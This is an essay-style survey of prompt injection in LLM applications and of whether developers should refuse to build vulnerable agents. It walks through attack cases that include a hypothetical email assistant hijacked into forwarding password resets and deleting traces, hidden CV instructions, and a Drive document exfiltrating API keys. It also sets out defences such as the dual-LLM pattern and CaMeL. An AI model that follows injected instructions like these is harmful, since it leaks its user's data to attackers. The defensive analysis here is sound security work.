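# Should developers refuse to build applications that cannot yet be made safe against prompt injection?

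## Prompt injection and the origin of the question

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which an attacker gets text into the model's input that changes what the application does. The attack matters more as companies connect models to mailboxes, web browsers and internal files, because a hijacked application can then send, delete or leak data in its user's name. No known defence inside the model is certain to stop it. Some security engineers have concluded that developers should refuse to build certain applications for now. Others disagree about which applications to refuse, or whether to refuse any.

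### One prompt, several authors

Most developers pay to use a language model run by a company such as OpenAI rather than train their own. Their software sends the model a piece of text, called the prompt, and receives text in return. Much of such an application is plain English. The developer writes the instructions once, and each time somebody uses the application, the software adds that person's input to the end, which programmers call concatenation.

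Simon Willison, an independent developer and co-creator of the web framework Django, used a translation app to show what can go wrong in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript* (2023). The fixed part of his prompt asked the model to translate the following text into French and return the result as JSON, a data format that other software can process. The user then typed a request to use the language of a stereotypical eighteenth-century pirate instead, followed by a sentence about a hole in the system's security. The model returned "Yer system be havin' a hole in the security", correctly wrapped in JSON. It had followed the developer's instruction about format but not the one to translate into French, and the software registered no error.

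That was a GPT-3 model. Its successor, GPT-4, was also vulnerable, although its separate slot for developers' instructions, the system prompt, had looked like a remedy. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) also got GPT-4 to produce pirate English, by typing a block of text that imitated a new system prompt and added an invented reply. He did not think this was a crisis, because the user who tricks the translation app is also the only person who sees the result.

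### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The pirate request is a direct prompt injection, because the user types the hostile text. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user writes the hostile text, and the model retrieves it in content such as an email, a document or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the term. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, but Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that fetches outside material puts strangers' words into its own prompt. An attacker therefore needs no access to the application and can simply leave the text where the software will pick it up, such as on a page that a search engine is likely to return, in a code repository or in an email.

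Injected text can be invisible to people. Mark Riedl, an academic, added a line in white text to the white background of his profile page, asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert, and Willison reported that Bing's chatbot described him as one. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more serious example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025. A recruiter's software uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter, who is the user, has done nothing wrong but gets a corrupted answer.

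Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its maker forbids, such as instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) distinguishes them by how the developer built the prompt. Prompt injection occurs only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety filters in the model itself. The maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions.

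The meaning of "prompt injection" has never quite settled. In January 2024 Willison complained that the US standards agency NIST had classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's text impersonates a source with more authority. The narrower usage, which excludes jailbreaking, is more helpful for a developer deciding what to build, because the two attacks have different victims and call for different remedies. Better moderation, which keeps a model from producing objectionable text, does not provide security, which keeps an attacker from leaking data or triggering actions. The analyst firm RedMonk drew this distinction between moderation and security when introducing an interview with Willison.

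### How a model comes to send email

A language model produces text and nothing else, so it takes some machinery to turn its output into an action. That machinery is the tool: a function the model can trigger, such as sending an email, running code or opening a web page. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, breaks the process into five steps:

1. The application sends the model a prompt together with a list of the available tools and the details each one needs.
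2. The model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details (for a weather tool, the location "Paris").
3. The application's own code runs the function.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with everything that went before.
5. The model returns a final answer, or another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats.

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Ordinary software carries out every action in that loop and can therefore block any of them. The danger arises because whatever a tool fetches goes back into the prompt, next to the developer's instructions and the user's request.

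Willison illustrates the danger with Marvin, an imaginary assistant that can read and summarise its owner's email and send replies. An attacker emails the owner, addressing Marvin by name and asking it to search the mailbox for "password reset", forward whatever it finds to the attacker's address, and then delete both the forwarded copies and the attacker's message. Willison gave only this email and the assistant's capabilities, but how the attack would proceed can be inferred from the way tool calls work.

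Nothing happens until the owner asks Marvin for a summary of the morning's mail and the application runs the tool that fetches new messages. The hostile email comes back as part of the result and enters the prompt, which now contains requests from the developer, the owner and the attacker. If the model follows the attacker's request, its next output is a tool call to search the mailbox for "password reset". The application runs the search because searching the mailbox is part of Marvin's job. Once the matching messages come back, the next tool call forwards them to the attacker, and further calls delete the traces. The owner reads the summary and has no reason to suspect anything, while the attacker has messages that could be used to set new passwords on the owner's accounts.

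Exfiltration is security engineers' term for the unauthorised transfer of private data to an attacker. The simplest way for an assistant to do this is to forward an email, but an assistant that cannot send email may still leak data. Willison, who had written a plug-in that let ChatGPT query his databases, showed that a prompt could make ChatGPT look up user records and put them in a web link. Anyone who clicked the link would send the records to the site's owner.

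Marvin was fictional, but it closely resembled a real prototype. A few weeks before Willison's talk, a developer named Justin Alvey had shown an assistant that ran on his phone, took spoken instructions, searched his email and sent replies. Alvey published part of his prompt, which taught the model to trigger a tool by writing a line in a certain format. Willison asked what would happen if somebody emailed Alvey a line in that format.

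### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack that web developers have known for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language in which applications query databases. Suppose a site looks up a user by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command:

`select * from users where username = '` + what the visitor typed + `'`

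If a visitor types a quotation mark, a semicolon and the words `drop table users` in place of a name, the input ends the developer's command and starts a new one, and the database deletes the table of users. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command with a placeholder for the name and send the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. This defence is reliable in the strict sense that it works whatever text the attacker writes.

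Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, where he hoped for a way to pass instructions in one parameter and data in another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note saying that this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

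The obstacle is how language models work. A model receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the likely next token. A database engine processes commands and values separately, but a language model, as David C explains, only predicts the next token, and it uses the developer's sentences and the attacker's sentences in the same prediction. A programmer who posts as glyph made a related point to Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*: SQL injection is a syntax error that a developer can correct, whereas ordinary language has no formal syntax to correct.

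Model makers have tried to supply the missing boundary with role tags, which label each stretch of text in the prompt as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. They train the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye and colleagues tested whether these tags determine which role the model internally assigns to a piece of text. They built classifiers that estimate that role from the model's internal activity, and ran them on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the same passages still scored 85 per cent as reasoning and 2 per cent as user text. The style of the writing had more influence than the tags, and an attacker can control the style. This was one conversation in one small model, gpt-oss-20b,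 though the researchers report the same pattern in other models for text that sounds like a user's.

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection does harm because it leads experienced web developers to assume that a proper fix exists. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection in the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This is an engineer's judgement about present models, and he does not prove it.

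### The confused deputy

He instead proposes an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

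Hardy explained that the compiler ran with authority from both the user and the company and had no way to keep the two apart. Marvin is in the same position. Its owner has given it full access to the mailbox, and when it acts on a stranger's request, the mail server detects only activity by a legitimate assistant.

Hardy could repair his compiler. He favoured a design in which whoever names a file must also supply permission to write to it, so that a user without that permission cannot make the compiler write there. David C, writing for a government security agency, argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" for which no such repair is available, and that developers can only make attacks rarer and less damaging. He cautiously advises against building some applications, saying that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language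 model.

### From a Twitter prank to the question of refusal

Several people noticed the weakness at about the same time. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made the report public that September. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credits the report to Jon Cefalu. The public learned of the attack from Riley Goodside, who on 11 September 2022 posted examples of GPT-3 writing "Haha pwned!!" instead of doing a translation task. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. Willison (2025) notes that *The Economist* has since written that he "and others" coined it independently.

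Within days, users were attacking a live product, a Twitter bot that the job site Remoteli.io ran to reply to posts about remote work using GPT-3. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) described how users could dictate the bot's replies. One got it to accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer. The damage was limited to embarrassment, but on 16 September Willison wrote that his amusement was turning into concern. He knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection, and he wanted to be confident that he could secure such software before he committed to shipping any.

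By the spring of 2023 developers were giving models tools, often using LangChain, a popular kit for connecting language models to data and other software. NVIDIA and others had found that certain LangChain plug-ins let an attacker run code on the host machine. The first public report dated from 30 January, and LangChain received the last of the series on 20 April. On 2 May, LangChain held an hour-long webinar on prompt injection. Harrison Chase, its co-founder and chief executive, hosted it, and the speakers included people from NVIDIA and the security company Robust Intelligence. Willison opened with the pirate and Marvin examples.

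Willison ended his talk by warning developers that somebody would want an application that nobody could yet build safely, because prompt injection had no solution, and so "sometimes we're gonna have to say no". He called this a miserable thing to have to do. Chase asked the first question. Willison had treated the hijacked Bing chatbot as a curiosity and assistants with tools as dangerous, so Chase asked how a developer should know where to draw the line, and whether people who left even a simple chatbot unprotected should not be allowed to release it. Willison said that this was a big question.

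Developers have since taken roughly three positions. Some hold, as Willison did in 2023, that until a reliable defence exists, a developer should refuse to build any application that injection could turn against its users. Others would build now, but only if ordinary software outside the model enforces design limits that prevent an attacker who takes over the model from doing serious damage. A third group would release capable agents with the best available mitigations, watch for attacks, and accept the remaining risk as they do in other software.

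## The case for refusing until a reliable defence exists

The case for refusing rests mostly on claims that Willison has made since 2022. Put as strongly as possible, it has five premises:

1. Attackers adapt. Someone who fails to hijack an application will reword the text and try again.
2. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks therefore gives little protection, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent and reuse whatever they find.
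3. No defence inside a language model comes with a guarantee that it will stop every attack.
4. In some applications a single successful attack does serious harm, for example by leaking the contents of a mailbox.
5. Developers should not expose people to serious harm that a determined attacker can probably bring about.

Developers should therefore wait to build those applications until a reliable defence exists.

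The first four premises are empirical, and better evidence could overturn any of them. The fifth is a judgement about acceptable risk. Someone can agree that attackers will eventually get through and still think the application worth having, much as people accept card payments despite the risk of fraud. The conclusion covers only the applications described in the fourth premise.

### How Willison reached the argument

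Willison (2022), who named the attack, argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* against using a second model to screen the input or output for injections, because an attacker can address that model too. For example, Marco Bueno wrote a prompt that asked the main model for a silly output and then asked the "injection detector" to report that no injection had taken place. Filters also block innocent text. Some early web forums stripped out anything resembling an HTML tag to keep out malicious scripts, so their users could no longer discuss HTML. Likewise, a translation app with an injection filter would refuse to translate Willison's post.

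Willison's main objection was that developers who patch a language model with another language model cannot know whether the patch is complete, because nobody fully understands what these models can do, including the people who make them. Anyone who can type English can also invent a new attack. By contrast, whoever finds an unprotected database query knows how to fix it for good. Willison concluded that a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is "no good", and that developers might have to leave some systems unbuilt "until we have a robust solution".

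He put this tentatively, near the end of a passage about learning to live with the problem. He asked whether anybody really cares if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer. Mitigations that work 95 per cent of the time might be good enough for some applications. Others could restrict their input to a kind that is easier to filter, or have a person approve the dangerous steps. Even when software tweeted a model's response or passed it to a programming language interpreter, he only warned its developers to think twice.

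Willison was much firmer at the LangChain webinar in May 2023, where he told the audience that in application security "99% is a failing grade" and that security based on probability "is no security at all". He said that if the industry had fought SQL injection with a defence that worked 99 per cent of the time, none of its data would be safe. He added that anything short of 100 per cent did not address the problem "in a responsible way", so his argument was about what developers owe other people as well as about engineering. Tools had also spread since the previous September, giving many more applications the power to do serious harm.

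Willison developed the point in late 2023 in an interview with the analyst Kate Holterhoff, published by RedMonk as *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. He said that hijacking a plain chatbot hurts only the person typing into it, and that the difficulty starts when a system that reads untrusted text can also access private data or take actions. He had been less relaxed about chatbots in May, when he told Harrison Chase that a web page which turned Bing's chatbot into an "evil psychotherapist" could do real damage. In the RedMonk interview he was nonetheless categorical that developers cannot build Marvin, his imaginary email assistant, unless they can prove to themselves that it will ignore instructions from strangers.

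He told Holterhoff that he regretted having to bring "massive stop energy" to the subject, because he preferred building things, and he promised to build Marvin as soon as he could work out how to do it safely. He also acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet lost money to a prompt injection. At that point, he based his belief that some applications were too dangerous to build on researchers' demonstrations and his expectation that real attacks would follow.

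### Browser agents and his position in 2026

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. He told users that the companies selling models "are not going to save us" and that users would have to avoid the combination themselves.

Willison saw agentic browser extensions, which let a model read and operate web pages in the user's own browser, as a clear case for refusal. On 24 August 2025 he wrote that he expected the concept to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a preview of one. In Anthropic's own tests of 123 attack cases, 23.6 per cent of attacks succeeded when the extension acted without supervision, and 11.2 per cent succeeded after the company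 added mitigations. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) praised Anthropic's openness but called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate".

Anthropic did not recommend using the extension unsupervised. By default, users were asked to choose which sites it could visit and to confirm risky actions such as purchases. Willison did not think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about such risks. His objection supports the fifth premise against the reply that users accept the danger when they install the product, because people can hardly give informed consent to a risk they have no means of judging.

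Willison nevertheless used the extension that December to find a forgotten setting in his account with the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, which took under two minutes. He called this "a very positive experience", though he had watched the agent "like a hawk" and remained deeply sceptical of the whole category.

A month later, the assistant he had warned about had become popular. OpenClaw is free software that connects a model to its owner's messages, files and accounts. More than 114,000 people starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub within two months of its release. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had not been "brave enough" to install it. He said the latest models were better at refusing malicious instructions but still "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". He understood why people ignored the danger,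 because the software was useful: one owner's assistant had bought him a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Willison predicted that people would take bigger and bigger risks until something terrible happened, and he wanted to know whether anybody could build a safe version.

The defences then improved. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw test assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) agreed that model makers' training seemed to have made attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying a production system in which an injection "could cause irreversible damage", because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

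That August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in most plans for Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode, a classifier model reviews the agent's actions before they run, instead of the agent constantly asking the user for approval. In a test Anthropic had commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models. Willison wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that he "would love to believe" the company had solved the problem for its users, but wanted more independent confirmation. The news made him keener to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

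In March 2026 Willison was still "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI", and in late August he agreed with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that agents at risk of attack belong in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files and network connections a program can reach. But his practical advice has changed. In 2023 he told developers not to build the application, and by 2026 he was telling them to build the agent without the dangerous access. This brings him close to the engineers who would build now within strict design limits, though he would still reject a Marvin with unrestricted access to the mailbox and the internet.

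### The NCSC and other critics

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. Writing for the centre, David C tells developers to first reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. If the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a ...". To gauge the impact when a model's output triggers tools, he suggests considering the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to those tools. Applying this test to his example of software that scores CVs, a recruiter would assume that candidates can set their own scores. A recruiter who could not accept that should find another way to sort applicants.

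This is milder than Willison's 2023 position, because it lets an organisation accept the risk once it understands it. But David C is more pessimistic than Willison, who asked developers to wait for a solution. David C sees a good chance that none will arrive, so an unsuitable use might stay unsuitable for as long as language models work as they do now.

He also gives a reason to decide early. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected themselves. Practice improved only after a decade of breaches. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications before accounting for prompt injection.

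Bruce Schneier, a widely read writer on computer security, wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) that no existing AI agent was secure against prompt injection. He considered any AI vulnerable if it might encounter untrusted input or training data, whether or not it held private data. He was responding to a demonstration by a researcher named Bargury, who hid a 300-word prompt in a document shared to a victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked ChatGPT for a summary, the hidden prompt contained instructions to search the drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use, and send them out in the address of an image. Schneier wrote that this should make everybody "stop and really think before deploying any AI agents".

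Schneier does not go as far as telling developers to refuse, and his later work describes a more limited agent as an alternative. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, he calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", though he also writes that nobody knows whether a model immune to it is possible. He suspects that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. At a drive-through restaurant he would give up smart, so the agent would understand food orders and pass everything else to a manager.

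In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (February 2026), Schneier, Brodt and colleagues again wrote that current technology offers no fix, but they advised defenders to assume that attackers will get in and to stop them afterwards. They describe an injection as the first of up to seven steps, which include finding out what the system can reach, spreading to other systems and finally stealing data or money. A defender can block any of the later steps, for example by restricting what the agent may do. They see no need to refuse to build these applications, because they think attackers can take over the model without serious harm following.

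Some researchers would rule out more applications than Willison does, and for other reasons. Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. An agent can also do damage through its own mistakes, so a perfect defence against prompt injection would not resolve their objection.

### When 99 per cent is a failing grade

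The case for Willison's rule is strong when attacks cost little to attempt. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts and 95 per cent after about 300. Sending 300 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. An attacker could also send one email to each of 10,000 people who use the same assistant and expect to hijack the assistant for about 100 of them.

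Attempts are not really independent, which can make matters worse. A filter may stop the same 99 per cent of possible attack texts every time and always miss the rest. An attacker who finds a text that the filter misses has an attack that always works. Willison told RedMonk that attackers might save such an attack for later, sell it, or post it on Reddit for thousands of people to use at once.

The rule is weaker where each failed attempt could get the attacker caught or blocked. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their text, so a developer who logs failed tool calls may catch them early. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the system blocks a sender after three failures, that sender has about a 3 per cent chance overall. Logging and blocking work best for a private system that outsiders cannot practise on. Anyone can buy a popular assistant, practise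 on their own copy and send the victim only the finished attack.

Irarrázaval's contest left the defender with $500 in model fees and a suspended Google account, but all 6,000 attacks failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally skilled, that would put the success rate below roughly one in 2,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This is far better than 99 per cent protection, but it describes only the people who entered the contest, and a specialist with more time might succeed more often.

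In September 2025 *The Economist* questioned the rule, arguing that AI developers should think like Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison mostly agreed about building software on language models but rejected the comparison for security. Attackers look for weak spots, so a safety margin calculated for chance failures, like those of poor iron, may not hold against them.

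The rule does not apply where a successful attack does little damage, as Willison accepted from the start. The expected loss from an application is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the damage each success does. Ten thousand attempts with a one in 2,000 chance of success would produce about five successes. Five mistranslated sentences would be a nuisance, whereas five leaked sets of medical records would be a disaster for the patients that could not be undone. Irreversibility, the test Willison used in June 2026, is therefore a better guide than the success rate alone.

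An imperfect defence may also be better than the protection people have now. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to supervise its coding agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the agent's auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of those commands. Willison accepted that auto mode was the better safeguard but pointed out that 11 per cent would still get through. The comparison helps people choose how to supervise an agent they have already decided to run, but it does not settle whether the agent should have dangerous powers.

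Refusals by a few careful developers may also do little to reduce the total harm, and could leave the market to less careful ones. A developer who declines to build Marvin protects her own users, but OpenClaw's popularity suggests that many of them will find a riskier assistant elsewhere. This does not refute the fifth premise, which concerns what a developer may do to other people.

### What would be reliable enough

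Willison has described the condition for lifting the refusal in several ways. In 2022 he wanted a strict separation between instructions and untrusted input. He noted in August 2024 that system prompts had not reliably provided this. By late 2023 he wanted a vendor to publish its code and training material and prove mathematically that no attack could get through, though he did not know how anyone could do this. In August 2026 he asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, a much easier condition to meet.

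If developers must refuse until a defence is mathematically proven, the refusal may never end. If testing is enough, somebody has to decide how many failed attacks are sufficient and how skilled the attackers must be, given the damage the application could do. A coding agent confined to a test machine might need only modest evidence, whereas one that can delete a company's production database would need much more. Willison has asked for more evidence but has not said how much.

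A system that scores well against prompt injection may also be open to other attacks. Within weeks of auto mode becoming the default, Rehberger reported an attack on it that worked 80 per cent of the time. He got Claude Code to download and unpack an archive and then run code that silently loaded a malicious file from it, which would have compromised the victim's machine. Willison first presented this as a failure of protection against prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed a hostile instruction.

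Developers can also remove the reason for refusing by making successful attacks harmless, without waiting for a better model. Willison welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released for ChatGPT in June 2026, because it limits outgoing network requests through deterministic safeguards that an attacker's text cannot override. OpenAI says hostile text can still enter the conversation and make an answer wrong. If an assistant's main danger is leaking private files, limiting those requests may be enough to make it worth building. It would not protect the recruiter, who is harmed by the false score itself.

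## The case for building only within strict design limits

Engineers who take the middle position assume that an attacker will eventually take over the model, and they build only applications that stay safe when that happens. They put deterministic safeguards in the ordinary software around the model, where the model's output cannot override them. For example, if an assistant has no tool for sending email, no injected prompt can make it send any.

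*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the guiding rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. David C recommends a simpler version, from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing someone's text has its privileges reduced to that person's. A stranger who emails you is not allowed to search your mailbox, so a model that has just read the stranger's email should not be able to either.

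A developer who follows this rule rejects certain designs, such as a single model that both reads strangers' email and can send messages, and sometimes has to give up the product as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and they advise developers to build agents for particular applications instead. Their position on all-purpose assistants is close to Willison's refusal.

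### The dual-model pattern

Willison himself proposed an early design of this kind, a week before he told the LangChain audience that developers would sometimes have to say no. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, asked what part of an assistant developers could responsibly build if nobody ever fixed the models. His answer divides the work among two models and a piece of ordinary software:

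- The privileged model takes the user's requests and can trigger tools, but never sees untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The developer assumes that it could turn hostile at any moment.
- The controller is the ordinary software. It runs the tools, stores the results and passes material between the models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The process runs as follows:

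1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it under the name `$VAR1`.
3. The controller does so, without showing the privileged model the text.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
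6. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user reads the summary.

If the email contains an instruction to forward password resets, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot forward anything. The privileged model sees only two variable names. Willison allowed it to see the quarantined model's answer only when the controller can check that answer against a fixed list. The quarantined model may label an email "urgent" or "not urgent", for example, because neither label can contain a new attack.

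Even with the models kept apart, private data could still leak, hidden in the address of a link or image in the summary, so Willison added that the assistant should show links and images only from approved sites. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it would be harder to build than an ordinary assistant and less pleasant to use.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Two years later, in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described a flaw in the pattern and a system they built to repair it, called CaMeL. Willison accepted their criticism and explained the repair in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

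In one example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the name and address, and somebody who has tampered with the notes can make it return a different address. The controller then sends the document to the attacker, who has changed a value that one step uses without adding any steps to the plan.

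In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of the Python programming language, before any outside text arrives. If the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about a meeting, the program looks roughly like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
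```

A custom interpreter runs the program and gives each variable tags, called capabilities, that record where the data came from and who may read it. Since `address` was extracted from `email`, which an outsider may have written, the interpreter treats both as untrusted. It then checks each tool call against a policy. In this example, the program can always fetch an email but can send one only to a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is not on the user's trusted list, the software asks the user before sending the email.

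Computer scientists call this kind of tracking information-flow control. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how the labels combine. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. For privacy, each document carries a list of permitted readers, and anything derived from two documents may go only to people on both lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the permitted readers of a joint summary are

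{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

An assistant that follows this rule can email the summary to B or C, but not to A or D.

CaMeL's guarantee holds whatever text the attacker writes, as long as the labels and policies are right. Outside text cannot add a tool call to the program, and data cannot go to a recipient whom the policy excludes. That makes CaMeL a reliable defence for the actions its policies cover, even though the models inside it remain easy to fool. CaMeL does not guarantee that a summary is true. Its developers say that prompt injection is "not fully solved", because users must write and maintain the security policies. Willison still called it the first credible mitigation he had seen that did not rely on more AI.

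### Six patterns and what they rule out

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six designs, including Willison's, and tried them on ten applications. CaMeL is an example of their "code-then-execute" pattern.

| Pattern | What the agent can do | What the design forbids | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Turn a request into one of a fixed list of actions | Returning the results of those actions to the model | Very little, but the agent cannot use anything it finds |
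| Plan-then-execute | Choose a list of tool calls, then run them and read the results | Adding or swapping tool calls after reading outside text | Altering the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Give each document to a separate model and combine the answers | Tools for those models, and answers that could carry an attack | Corrupting the answer about the attacker's own document |
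| Dual-model | Plan with tools and handle outside text through variables | Outside text in the planner's prompt, and tools for the model that reads it | Changing what a variable contains |
| Code-then-execute | Write a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Changes to the program once outside text arrives | Changing text that passes through the program, unless a policy blocks it |
| Context-minimisation | Use a person's request to choose an action or query | Keeping that request in the prompt when the model writes its answer | Influencing which action or query the model chooses |

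The last pattern deals with hostile text in the user's own message. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slip in an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's words before the model writes up the result.

How much protection a design pattern gives depends on the tools the assistant can use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that organises files and commits in advance to using only two commands, `find` to search for files and `mv` to move them. An injection could still get the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A developer gets more safety by giving each file to a separate model and accepting only a yes or no, or a category from a list, as its answer.

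The same approach gives some protection to the recruiter who receives a doctored CV. A separate, isolated model could read each CV and fill in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and other software could rank the results. A dishonest candidate could still inflate his own score but could not get the system to mark down his rivals.

The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for programming agents severely limits what the agent can read. The agent never sees outside code or documentation, only a strictly formatted description of the functions it can call, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. It therefore works without the explanations and worked examples that programmers rely on when they use unfamiliar software.

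### Marvin rebuilt

A developer could rebuild Marvin with the code-then-execute pattern and CaMeL's tracking. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the privileged model writes a short program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and displays the summary. The attacker's message about password resets reaches only the quarantined model. The program contains no step that searches the mailbox or forwards anything, so the worst result is a misleading summary.

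With these rules and Willison's limits on links in force, Marvin can no longer do the following on its own:

- **Carry out requests that arrive by email.** If a colleague sends ten action items, Marvin can copy them to the owner's to-do list, but it cannot book the meetings or send the files she asks for.
- **Decide what to do after reading.** "Deal with anything urgent" works only if the program already has a branch for each kind of urgent message.
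- **Write to an address it found in a message,** unless the owner already trusts that address.
- **Share private information with somebody new,** even if the owner would have been happy to share it.
- **Show links or images from unfamiliar sites,** including harmless ones.

The owner can approve some of these actions one at a time. The assistant can still do much of its ordinary work, such as reporting on the status of a project or telling the owner's regular collaborators about a holiday. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the limits to interfere little with most uses of an email assistant, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes.

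Replies to strangers remain hard to secure. Suppose the owner asks Marvin to answer an attacker's email using information from recent messages. The quarantined model reads the attacker's text along with the private messages, so a hidden instruction could get it to encode confidential details in the reply using invisible characters. CaMeL's tracking can hold the reply for approval because the reply draws on private mail, but the draft would look normal to the owner.

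### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers often measure how much these limits reduce agents' usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents perform tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software, with attacks planted in the emails, files and web pages they read. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report that CaMeL and FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks information flow, reduce task completion on it by up to 30 per cent.

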